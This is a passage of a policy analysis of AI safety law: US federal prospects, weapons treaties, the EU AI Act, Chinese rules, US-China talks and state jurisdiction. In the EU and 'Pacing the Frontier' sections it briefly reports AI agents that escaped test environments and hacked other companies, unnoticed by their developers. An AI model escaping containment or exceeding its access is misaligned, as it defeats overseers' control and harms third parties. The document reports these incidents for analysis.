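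The public would probably support a law. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 65 percent of Americans, and 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure, transparency and outside audits.

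Winning enough votes for a federal minimum would be harder. From January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. That is enough to pass the bill in the House without any Republicans, but supporters would need four more votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. If President Trump vetoed the bill, they would need two-thirds of each house, including up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The White House has spent a year asking Congress to remove state laws, so the president seems likely to veto a bill that protects the strictest ones unless it offers him something else.

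Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take part of their jurisdiction. The FRONTIER Act will compete for time with other bills, including one from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar that would ban the release of superintelligent AI and one from Ted Lieu that would require a means of shutting AI systems down. Since the current Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce H.R. 9925.

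In a statement on Capitol Releases, Trahan says Congress must act before the next major incident. It might take an incident to get 11 Republican senators to override a veto. Without one, the most likely federal law is a compromise closer to the July text than to Trahan's federal minimum, because Obernolte and the White House both want uniform rules and Democrats could ask for strong federal duties in return. The most likely outcome for 2027 may still be no federal law. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on January 1 whether or not Congress acts.

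## The case for international coordination

Even the strongest version of the FRONTIER Act would bind only companies within reach of US courts. Someone abroad could prepare an attack on Americans with a model from a company that does no business in the United States, and a contagious disease released abroad would spread across the border. Supporters of international coordination conclude that national law, like state law, can't protect people from the risks posed by companies outside its jurisdiction.

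Supporters of international coordination have different aims. Disarmament specialists want governments to strengthen the weapons treaties. More than a thousand employees of AI companies want the tools for an internationally agreed slowdown. American and Chinese officials have a more modest aim, to warn each other about serious incidents. None of this would replace domestic law, because a government that signs an agreement still has to make its own companies comply.

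### Why borders matter, and why agreements often fail

In the Harvard Belfer Center report *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are giving new actors biological capabilities that only state programmes once had. They consider the risk to the United States and its allies potentially catastrophic. If they are right, an attack could begin in many more places, including countries with no rules on AI.

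A safeguard in one country is also more effective when other countries have one. Suppose ten companies in ten countries offer equally capable models, and nine block dangerous requests. A persistent attacker who can reach all ten will use the tenth, especially if anyone can download it, so the nine safeguards do little to stop them. In practice some models are more capable than others, and safeguards on the best ones help until other companies catch up. A country with leading developers therefore has a reason to act alone if it has to.

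Critics reply that international agreements are slow, hard to verify, and binding only on those who choose to comply. Good evidence supports all three objections. The Soviet Union joined the treaty against biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Syria used chemical weapons after joining the treaty that bans them.

Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, illustrate the delay. In November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to spend two more years on a possible accord, without committing to binding rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who said this was the 14th year of discussion. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Activists blamed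 Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. An agreement on weapons misuse might be easier to reach, because several governments want autonomous weapons but none wants terrorists to have a pathogen.

### What the weapons treaties could require

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, promise never to develop, produce or keep biological agents that have no peaceful justification. The ban covers agents of any origin, so it already applies to those designed with AI. Article IV requires each member to prohibit and prevent such activity on its own territory. The members could agree at a review conference that this duty includes making AI developers test their models for biological uplift. Each government would still have to pass and enforce its own law requiring the tests.

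The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties but no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). A country that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Nobody can use the treaty to demand access to a laboratory, let alone an AI company's test results.

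Members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen it, and verification is on the group's agenda. One of the bodies they are negotiating would review developments in science and technology, which would give members a regular place to discuss AI. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, an article for the UN's disarmament research institute, Khotcholava (2026) argues that any new measures must cover AI-enabled threats. Meyer, who also chairs the working group, opened its August session by citing recent reports of AI-designed viruses not previously seen in nature.

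That session produced only a procedural report. By its end, delegates had agreed 93.5 percent of the draft text formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group had only five working days left, in December. The talks may be further from success than the figure suggests, because the remaining text includes the hardest points. On the opening day, delegations had declined to confirm several paragraphs they had already accepted informally. The Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The next review conference is in 2027 and the one after that in 2032, so a failure could delay agreement by years.

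The American position is unclear. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, a pledge the Carnegie Endowment called unexpected. Washington had opposed verification mechanisms for more than two decades, as The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* recounts. In August 2026, the US delegation was still raising questions about the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification, according to CBW Events' *WG9* (2026).

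An AI system could help members of the Biological Weapons Convention compare declarations, trade records and scientific publications, and spot inconsistencies between them. But Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that AI cannot create a verification regime to which members have not agreed. Nor can it get inspectors into a building if a government refuses to admit them.

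The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows what members can achieve when they accept inspections. Governments declare their relevant chemical sites, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit them. In 2023, the inspectors finished verifying the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. A member that suspects another of a violation can also demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in that member's territory, although no member has ever done so.

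The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids members to help anyone make chemical weapons "in any way", so a government that knowingly gave terrorists an AI model for that purpose would presumably violate it. Routine inspections, however, look for chemicals and production equipment. The treaty doesn't specify how much help with toxic substances a model may give, and an inspector visiting a data centre would have no agreed method for deciding whether a model gave too much. Members would have to negotiate both the limit and the method.

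**Resolution 1540.** The treaties mainly restrain governments, but most worries about AI uplift concern individuals and small groups. The Security Council addressed such non-state actors in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member, including countries that never joined the treaties. It requires governments to outlaw attempts by these actors to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials with measures such as secure storage and export checks.

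The resolution defines "related materials" to include technology on a country's control list that people could use to design or make these weapons. A government could therefore list the weights of a dangerous model and treat them much as it treats sensitive equipment. The resolution doesn't clearly oblige it to do so, and has no provision on testing models before release. The committee that oversees the resolution reviews governments' reports and arranges assistance, but it cannot inspect a company or punish a country.

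Resolution 1540 also leaves a gap by not naming radiological weapons. A separate convention on nuclear terrorism requires its members to criminalise the malicious use of radioactive material, but it binds fewer states and has no rules on AI. This gap matters because radiological attack planning was the only area in which Amazon's testers found material uplift.

### The European Union's rules

The European Union has the most demanding international rules on frontier models. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate smaller models that it considers just as dangerous.

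Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act states these duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Developers that don't sign the code must show in some other way that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed.

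In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) compare Chinese, European and American rules. They explain that every signatory to the code must consider four risks: CBRN attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For CBRN, developers must assess whether a model makes it significantly easier to obtain or use such weapons, or makes an attack significantly worse. They must also define risk tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the abilities of existing models, and estimate when they might reach it, which gives authorities some time to prepare.

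Under California's law, a developer that finds serious uplift before release might not have to tell any official. If it had signed the European code, it would have to describe its risk assessment in a report to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models. It would also have to decide whether the risk was acceptable and, if not, hold the model back or add safeguards. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as it sets its own thresholds in California, but the AI Office can challenge them.

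The code also requires faster warning of some dangers. Signatories must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and serious cybersecurity breaches within five. A theft of model weights counts as such a breach even if nobody has been hurt, whereas the state laws don't require a report of the theft until it leads to an injury.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, and order corrective measures, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Next Web's *The EU can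 now inspect AI models* notes that the powers cover any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, and that refusing a request for information is itself punishable.

So far, the European Commission has used its powers under the EU AI Act to request information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August, some about safety, security and outside testing, and others about copyright and training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the recipients included Chinese companies, so these rules already have a wider practical reach than any American law on frontier safety.

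In early November, the office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Commissioner Henna Virkkunen as saying that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. These cases involved hacking rather than weapons, but they suggest that a duty to report does little if the developer doesn't notice an incident.

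The AI Office also has trouble examining models itself. In May 2026, before its enforcement powers began, the Commission was still discussing access with OpenAI and Anthropic, and The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that only Britain's AI Security Institute had been able to test Anthropic's Mythos directly. The Commission can now compel access and is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Expertise may be harder to obtain than access. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that judged the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030.

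A European ban on a model would not stop people elsewhere from using it, so Europe's rules protect Europeans from biological attack mainly when a developer responds by changing its model everywhere.

### What China requires

China already requires the kind of approval that California gave up. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion have had to register it and pass a security assessment before launch. Broadly, this lets Chinese regulators hold back a model, a power that California's law does not give officials. California's law covers weapons risk, however, while the Chinese assessment focuses on other matters. Zhang and colleagues list socialist values, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability among its criteria, and a national standard from 2025 covers 31 categories of risk in similar areas.

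China's government has been paying more attention to catastrophic risks from AI. Its February 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Its non-binding framework, updated that September, names the spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons among the risks of AI and acknowledges that people could misuse open models.

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a voluntary framework that is the closest Chinese equivalent to an American company's safety framework. It sets "yellow lines", which call for extra safeguards and oversight, and "red lines", which can lead a developer to restrict further development or release. Lowering the barriers to obtaining harmful biological agents is a red line, and the framework suggests tests of biological knowledge to check for it.

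Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to assess their models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Outsiders have few ways to check whether they do. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but did not publish the evaluations. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require frontier safety policies and evaluations of catastrophic risk. They see a global convergence around such policies. The documents do seem to have similar contents, but that is weaker evidence that an American and a Chinese laboratory would reach the same verdict on the same model.

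### Joint testing by government institutes

Governments could reduce that uncertainty by testing models together. In November 2024, ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, launched an international network of AI safety institutes. China was not among them. In the network's first three joint exercises, the institutes ran the same tests on the same models to see how far their methods agreed. The exercises covered general knowledge, performance in different languages, and the behaviour of AI agents on tasks involving fraud, data leaks and hacking.

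A small change in the wording of a question, its translation or the number of attempts can alter a model's score. Those exercises dealt with this problem, which has to be solved before testing for weapons uplift, and did not measure uplift itself. If two governments disagree about a model, they need to know whether the difference comes from the model or the test.

The better precedent for biology is a pair of joint tests that the American and British institutes ran in late 2024, on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. Both tests covered biological abilities. Two close allies with a long history of sharing secrets could do this fairly easily. It would be harder for a network of ten members, because a good test of weapons knowledge contains information an attacker would want, and each additional member is another place it could leak from.

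Political interest in safety has also declined since the network began. CSIS observes that the international AI summits have shifted from safety towards investment, sovereignty and adoption. The 2025 meeting in Paris was called the "AI Action Summit" and the 2026 meeting in India the "AI Impact Summit", while the American and British institutes both dropped "safety" from their names. The institutes' technical work can continue under the new names, but ministers focused on announcing investments have less reason to ask about it.

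### Talks between the United States and China, and at the UN

The United States and China began formal talks on AI risk in Switzerland in 2024, with poor results. The Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls, according to participants interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally regards American proposals to limit a technology as a trap. The two governments nevertheless agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

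The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing AI talks with China until spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos, which was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, alarmed both governments. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under Trump by late September. Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

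The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists bioweapons, hacking and out-of-control agents among the risks of shared concern. It also quotes investor Stephen Wu, who asked how the agreement would define an incident and who would be at each end of the communication channel. Both questions would matter if a Chinese company discovered that an American user was trying to make a pathogen with its model. An official in Beijing would need to know whether the channel covered attempted misuse, and whom to call. In ABP Live's *Trump Hails 'Very Productive' Talks With Xi Jinping, Says 'Tremendous Things' Ahead*, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer acknowledged that most governments have no dedicated AI department.

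Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI.) After the meeting, Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That could reduce the danger of an accidental war, but it does not address the risk of terrorists using chatbots.

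Trump said at the same summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Guo Shan, an analyst at Hutong Research, said safety talks had probably become less likely after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, because Beijing no longer knew whom in the administration it could talk to. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

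The UN offers a wider forum with less power. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and scheduled the dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. Both deal only with non-military uses. The panel can summarise research on how much AI helps people build weapons for governments that lack their own specialists. Neither body can require a company to run a test or a government to pass a law.

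### "Pacing the Frontier"

In "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on July 28, 2026, staff at the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of deliberately slowing AI development. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the letter as a request for tools to use if a slowdown becomes necessary, rather than a call to slow down at once. A few days later, Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

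AI companies may find it hard to slow down without help from Washington. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likens their situation to one in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. A company that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to one that continues. The same holds between countries, so an American law that slowed American companies could help foreign ones catch up.

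An agreement can change this if each party can see that the others are keeping to it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by thezvi, quotes a statement in which OpenAI endorsed the effort. The post argues for laying the groundwork early because cooperation will otherwise come too late or rely on much worse mechanisms. A September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) calls on the laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves immediately, with independent verification and without waiting for governments. Companies could start that sooner, but competitors who agree to hold back products might need protection from antitrust law, and an agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones.

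The letter concerns the pace of AI development in general, and weapons are only one reason to care about that pace. It bears directly on biological risk because new models appear before a large laboratory trial of uplift can finish. A slower pace would let researchers complete trials while people still use the models tested, but it would not affect models already in circulation.

### What inspectors could check

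A treaty that limited AI development would need a way to detect cheating. Large training runs are the most promising target because they need so many specialised chips. As an illustration, take Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and assume that it achieves 40 percent of that in practice. The number of chips needed to finish a run in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) is

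chips = total operations ÷ (0.4 × 10^15 × 7.8 million)

The table also assumes that each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws about 1.4 kilowatts.

| Training run | Chips for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations (threshold in the US state laws) | about 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10^25 operations (threshold in the EU) | about 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10^22 operations (modest retraining of an existing model) | about 3 | 4.5 kilowatts |

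A site with 32,000 chips is hard to hide because it needs a large building, a grid connection and cooling equipment, some of which satellites can see. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so governments could record who buys them and require owners to account for them later. Newer chips do several times as much work, which lowers the numbers in the table, but the largest runs would still be visible.

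A company in one country can rent computing power in another, so inspectors would need customer records as well as the number and location of chips. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese firms from using them remotely.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. In principle, a developer could keep a log of its training and save copies of the model along the way, and inspectors could rerun short segments to check whether the log was accurate. These methods are still at the research stage. They would bring inspectors close to trade secrets and, in some data centres, military secrets. A country that thinks it is ahead in AI has the most to lose from such access.

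The third row of the table describes the case that matters most for weapons. Someone who already has a capable model could retrain it on biological data with a handful of chips in an ordinary office, and no plausible inspection system would find the chips. Inspectors can confirm that a stockpile of nerve agent has been destroyed, but they could not confirm that every copy of a model had been, because the weights of even a very large model fit on a portable drive. They also could not monitor what every user asks a model that runs on a private computer. A limit on operations would also need regular revision as training gets cheaper.

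Detection need not be certain to be useful. A government that considers only its own interests will cheat if

G > p × L

where G is what it gains by cheating, p is the chance that others catch it, and L is what it loses if they do. If cheating would bring a lead worth $100 billion and discovery would cost $200 billion in sanctions and lost trade, inspections deter it only if they catch cheats more than half the time. But if a government believes that the lead would be decisive, G becomes so large that hardly any realistic inspection system would deter it. Verification therefore works best on limits that countries would only moderately like to break.

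### Four designs compared

International coordination could range from a shared vocabulary to a treaty with inspectors. These options differ mainly in how much trust and consent they need.

| Design | What it needs to work | Where it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared standards | Agreed definitions and test methods, and national regulators who apply them | Much overlap on paper between the EU, China and the US states |
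| Joint testing and incident alerts | Access to models, secure handling of results, a definition of an incident, and someone to answer the call | Some joint tests among allies; a US–China channel agreed but not clearly working |
| Aligned export controls | Cooperation among the few countries that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them, and action against smuggling | US controls on chips, with disputes inside the administration about how strict to be |
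| Treaty with verification | Consent of at least the United States and China, inspections, and penalties that matter | No negotiations |

Shared standards are the easiest form of international coordination, and companies have their own reasons to want them. They would let one country use test results from another, but a government that adopts the standards can still enforce them badly. Joint testing adds a check on poor enforcement, because a second laboratory can notice a danger that the first one missed.

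Incident alerts may reduce weapons risk the most relative to what countries must give up. Neither country would have to slow its companies or admit inspectors, and both would want to know if a dangerous model had been stolen. The critics' point about compliance is weaker here, because even partial reporting gives the other side information it would otherwise lack. But a government may hesitate to report an embarrassing failure, or suspect that a warning is a trick. A channel that officials have tested on minor incidents is more likely to work in an emergency.

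Aligned export controls are the only design that does not need the target's consent, so they appeal to people who doubt that China would keep an agreement. They can slow the development of rival models, but chips also have uses in medicine and commerce, and the controls do not stop anyone from copying a finished model. They also make the other designs harder, as the 2024 talks with China showed. The November restrictions took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. Washington may have to decide how much safety cooperation to give up for a longer technological lead.

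A treaty with verification would do the most to reduce the risk from future models, but it is also the least likely option. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Such a treaty also would not reach small retraining projects or existing copies of models, which are a large part of the weapons problem. It would therefore address the race between leading developers better than the threat from a lone attacker.

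States can contribute to shared standards, as California has done. The other designs need federal officials because the Constitution bars states from making treaties, the Commerce Department runs export controls, and foreign governments will share secrets with the federal government before they share them with California. If China warned the White House about a stolen model, no state law could require federal officials to pass the warning on.

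## Whether a state may regulate developers beyond its borders

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the model it has trained, wherever the company's offices are. If a state could regulate only companies within its borders, a developer could avoid its rules by moving.

Suppose a large developer has all its offices and data centres in Texas and sells access to its model in California. It has published no safety framework, and California's attorney general asks a California court to penalise it. The court would have to decide whether it has jurisdiction over the company, whether California may regulate what the company does in Texas, whether federal law or foreign policy displaces SB 53, and whether the state can make a company publish an account of its own risks.

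### Whether a California court can hear the case

The Constitution's guarantee of due process limits a court's power over a particular defendant, which is called "personal jurisdiction". A company can be sued over anything in the states where it is at home, usually where it is incorporated and where it has its headquarters. In any other state, the lawsuit must relate to business the company deliberately did there.

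The leading case is *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021). A Montana driver died in a Ford Explorer that the company had designed in Michigan, built in Kentucky and first sold in Washington state. Ford argued that nothing it had done in Montana caused the crash. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case go ahead in Montana because Ford had advertised, sold and serviced Explorers there for years. The Court held that a lawsuit can relate to a company's business in a state without resulting from it.

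The Texas developer is in a weaker position than Ford was, because it sold this very model to Californians. The Court said in *Ford* that it was not deciding how the rules apply to internet transactions. But the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, took a broad view in *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025). It let a Californian sue a Canadian company whose software had collected data from his phone, even though the company treated Californians like everyone else. A developer with paying customers in California would struggle to show that its links to the state were weaker than Shopify's.

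SB 53's rule on internal use could be harder to enforce. Suppose the company also has a second model that only its staff in Texas use. SB 53 requires the company to send California regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from that use. The attorney general would have to argue that a missing summary about the second model relates to sales of the first, perhaps because staff used one to build the other. No court has considered an argument like this.

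### What the Commerce Clause still forbids

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have long inferred that this power also limits state laws even where Congress has not legislated, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. Its least disputed rule is that states may not favour their own businesses over those of other states. SB 53 treats Californian and Texan developers alike, and many of the companies it burdens are Californian, so it would be hard to present as protectionist.

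A state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike can still fail the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had required a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state, mainly so that the fruit would carry Arizona's name. The grower would have had to build a $200,000 packing plant, though it already had one 31 miles away in California. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement and said that a law fails if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its claimed local benefits.

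The *Pike* test handles spillovers oddly because it weighs *local* benefits against burdens on trade throughout the country. In the earlier example of a safeguard that California would reject, the state received $57.5 million of the benefits, while other states bore $120 million of the costs. A judge who applied *Pike* to those figures would find that the burden elsewhere was about twice the local benefit, and might strike down a rule that left the country $300 million better off. Judges rarely have such figures, and nobody knows what ratio would be "clearly excessive".

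The Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel conditions, wherever the farm was. California consumes about 13 percent of the country's pork and produces hardly any, so nearly all the farmers who had to change their methods were in other states. The producers argued that a state may not control business outside its borders. All nine justices rejected the idea that a law is invalid merely because it has large effects in other states.

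The producers also lost under *Pike*, by five votes to four. Four justices in the majority thought the producers had not alleged a substantial burden on interstate trade. The fifth, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, thought they had, but voted against them because she thought judges cannot weigh economic costs against a moral concern for animals. The four dissenters would have let the case continue, citing a 9.2 percent rise in production costs, or roughly $290 million to $350 million in total.

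Five justices therefore considered the burden substantial, so *Ross* does not protect every state law from challenge. A later challenger might win if the burden were as heavy and the benefits were easier to weigh against financial costs. SB 53 is unlikely to be that case because large developers were already publishing much of what it requires, so its costs are probably a small fraction of the pork rule's.

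Perault and Ramaswamy's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025) makes the fullest case that state laws of this kind go too far. Both work for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. They accept that states may punish harmful uses of AI within their borders, such as fraud, but think only Congress should regulate the development of models for a national market.

Perault and Ramaswamy's best point is that AI developers have fewer choices than the pork producers, who could follow California's rule everywhere, set aside some pigs for California, or stop selling there. A developer cannot publish a safety framework that covers only the model's risks in California. It may also be unable to pass the cost to its customers, because the leading companies offer free versions of their models. If New York's rules made free versions too expensive to offer, they argue, people in every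 state could lose them.

They also doubt that much local benefit offsets these costs, since a malicious developer could complete all the paperwork and still offer a dangerous product. This criticism applies to SB 53, which does not require any particular level of safety.

But the Texas developer does have a choice, because it sells access through accounts and can refuse customers in California. Refusing them would be expensive, but many pork producers could not realistically leave California either, as Justice Brett Kavanaugh pointed out, and they still lost their case. The argument that a developer has no choice is stronger for open-weight models, because a company that lets anyone download its model cannot keep it out of one state. The weak local benefit matters less when the burden is also small. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote before Newsom signed SB 53 and before New York weakened its RAISE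 Act. Their most serious example, a start-up that could not release its model, does not fit either law as it now stands.

**The argument that the laws are valid.** Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh, two law professors, argued in 2023 that the dormant Commerce Clause leaves states considerable room to regulate online services, largely because companies can now tell where their users are. Lawyers for businesses read *Ross* similarly. According to Winston & Strawn's *Supreme Court Limits Challenges to State Laws and Regulatory Authority*, even unwise state laws with significant effects elsewhere are unlikely to fail unless they are deliberately protectionist. That may be slightly too confident, because six justices wanted to keep the *Pike* test.

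Courts also consider whether state rules contradict one another. In 1959, the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law requiring a type of mudguard on lorries that was illegal in Arkansas. The three frontier laws do not contradict one another in this way. *Eliminating State Law “Obstruction” of National Artificial Intelligence Policy*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, suggests that this part of the doctrine would naturally apply to the internet, so it could matter if later AI laws conflicted.

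*Ross* concerned pork sold in California, and a state has a much weaker case when it directly regulates a transaction that takes place entirely elsewhere. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a 2025 ruling in which the Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota law on drug prices because it controlled sales between manufacturers and wholesalers outside the state. The law applied only to drugs that eventually reached someone in Minnesota, so a link to local consumers does not always save a law.

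California would argue that SB 53 resembles the pork rule because it sets conditions for a product that Californians use. The developer would answer that the pork law applied to sales, while SB 53 applies to any company that has trained a large enough model, whether or not it sells anything in the state. The legislature could have avoided this argument by limiting the law to developers that do business in California, as it did in its climate disclosure laws. Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of Climate-Related Financial Risk Act Disclosure Obligation* (2025) reports that regulators proposed to define "doing business" in those laws as actively engaging in any transaction for financial gain, a definition that would clearly cover the Texas company.

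Texas claims similar authority over companies elsewhere. Its AI law covers private businesses whose products or services Texans use, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). If California could not regulate the Texas developer, parts of the Texas law might be open to the same challenge.

### Whether federal law already displaces SB 53

Congress can preempt a state law expressly, but no federal statute does so for frontier AI. Preemption can also be implied. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both state and federal law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Field preemption applies when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for the states, as it has with nuclear safety.

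The developer might argue that only the federal government may regulate weapons of mass destruction. Federal criminal law already covers biological and chemical weapons, and Congress passed the chemical weapons statute to carry out a treaty. But states, including California, have their own laws against such weapons. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to apply the federal chemical weapons statute to a woman who had put irritant chemicals on a rival's door handle and car, partly because Congress had not clearly said that it meant to take over the punishment of local crime from the states. *Bond* suggests that courts will not readily infer that Congress meant to exclude states from the whole subject.

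SB 53's disclosure requirements could conflict with federal law, which restricts the release of nuclear weapons secrets. Results from testing a model for nuclear risks could contain such secrets. SB 53 avoids most of this problem by letting developers redact material to protect national security.

Courts may also be reluctant to treat disclosure rules as indirect safety regulation. In *Chamber of Commerce v. California Air Resources Board* (2025), business groups argued that the federal Clean Air Act displaced SB 261, a California law that makes large companies report their financial risks from climate change. They said the state was trying to shame companies into cutting emissions. Judge Otis Wright dismissed the claim because a company could comply by publishing a report, without cutting emissions. SB 53 goes further, since a developer must also follow the framework it publishes. But the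 developer writes that framework, and states have long punished out-of-state sellers that break promises to their customers.

### Foreign policy and the ban on state treaties

A state law can also fail because it interferes with foreign policy. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies that did business with Burma when they bid for state contracts. Congress had given the president flexible powers over sanctions on Burma, and the state's rigid penalties weakened the president's bargaining position.

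*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is more relevant to SB 53 because it concerned a disclosure law. California had required insurers to publish details of policies they and their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their families make claims. The federal government had signed agreements with Germany and other countries that favoured voluntary settlements through an international commission. The Court held, by five votes to four, that California's law interfered with this policy, even though Congress had passed no statute against it. The dissenters objected that the agreements did not mention state disclosure laws.

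A president could try to use *Garamendi* against SB 53 if the United States made an agreement about AI with another country. For example, if the United States and China agreed that companies would report serious incidents confidentially and only to the two national governments, California's requirement that companies report to its emergency office might conflict with that agreement. The two countries have agreed to set up an incident channel, but nothing known about it restricts reports to a state. President Trump's statement that he opposes "globalist regulation" would not be enough to override SB 53, because the Court in *Garamendi* relied on signed agreements and a consistent policy.

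The Constitution bars states from making treaties and requires them to get the consent of Congress for any "agreement or compact" with a foreign power. A state may still copy foreign rules, and courts have allowed some cooperation. In 2020, a federal judge rejected the Trump administration's argument that California had made an unlawful treaty or compact when it linked its carbon market with Quebec's. California could therefore probably exchange test methods with Britain's AI Security Institute, but it could not make a binding pact with China to limit how powerful American models may become.

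### Why an executive order cannot do it alone

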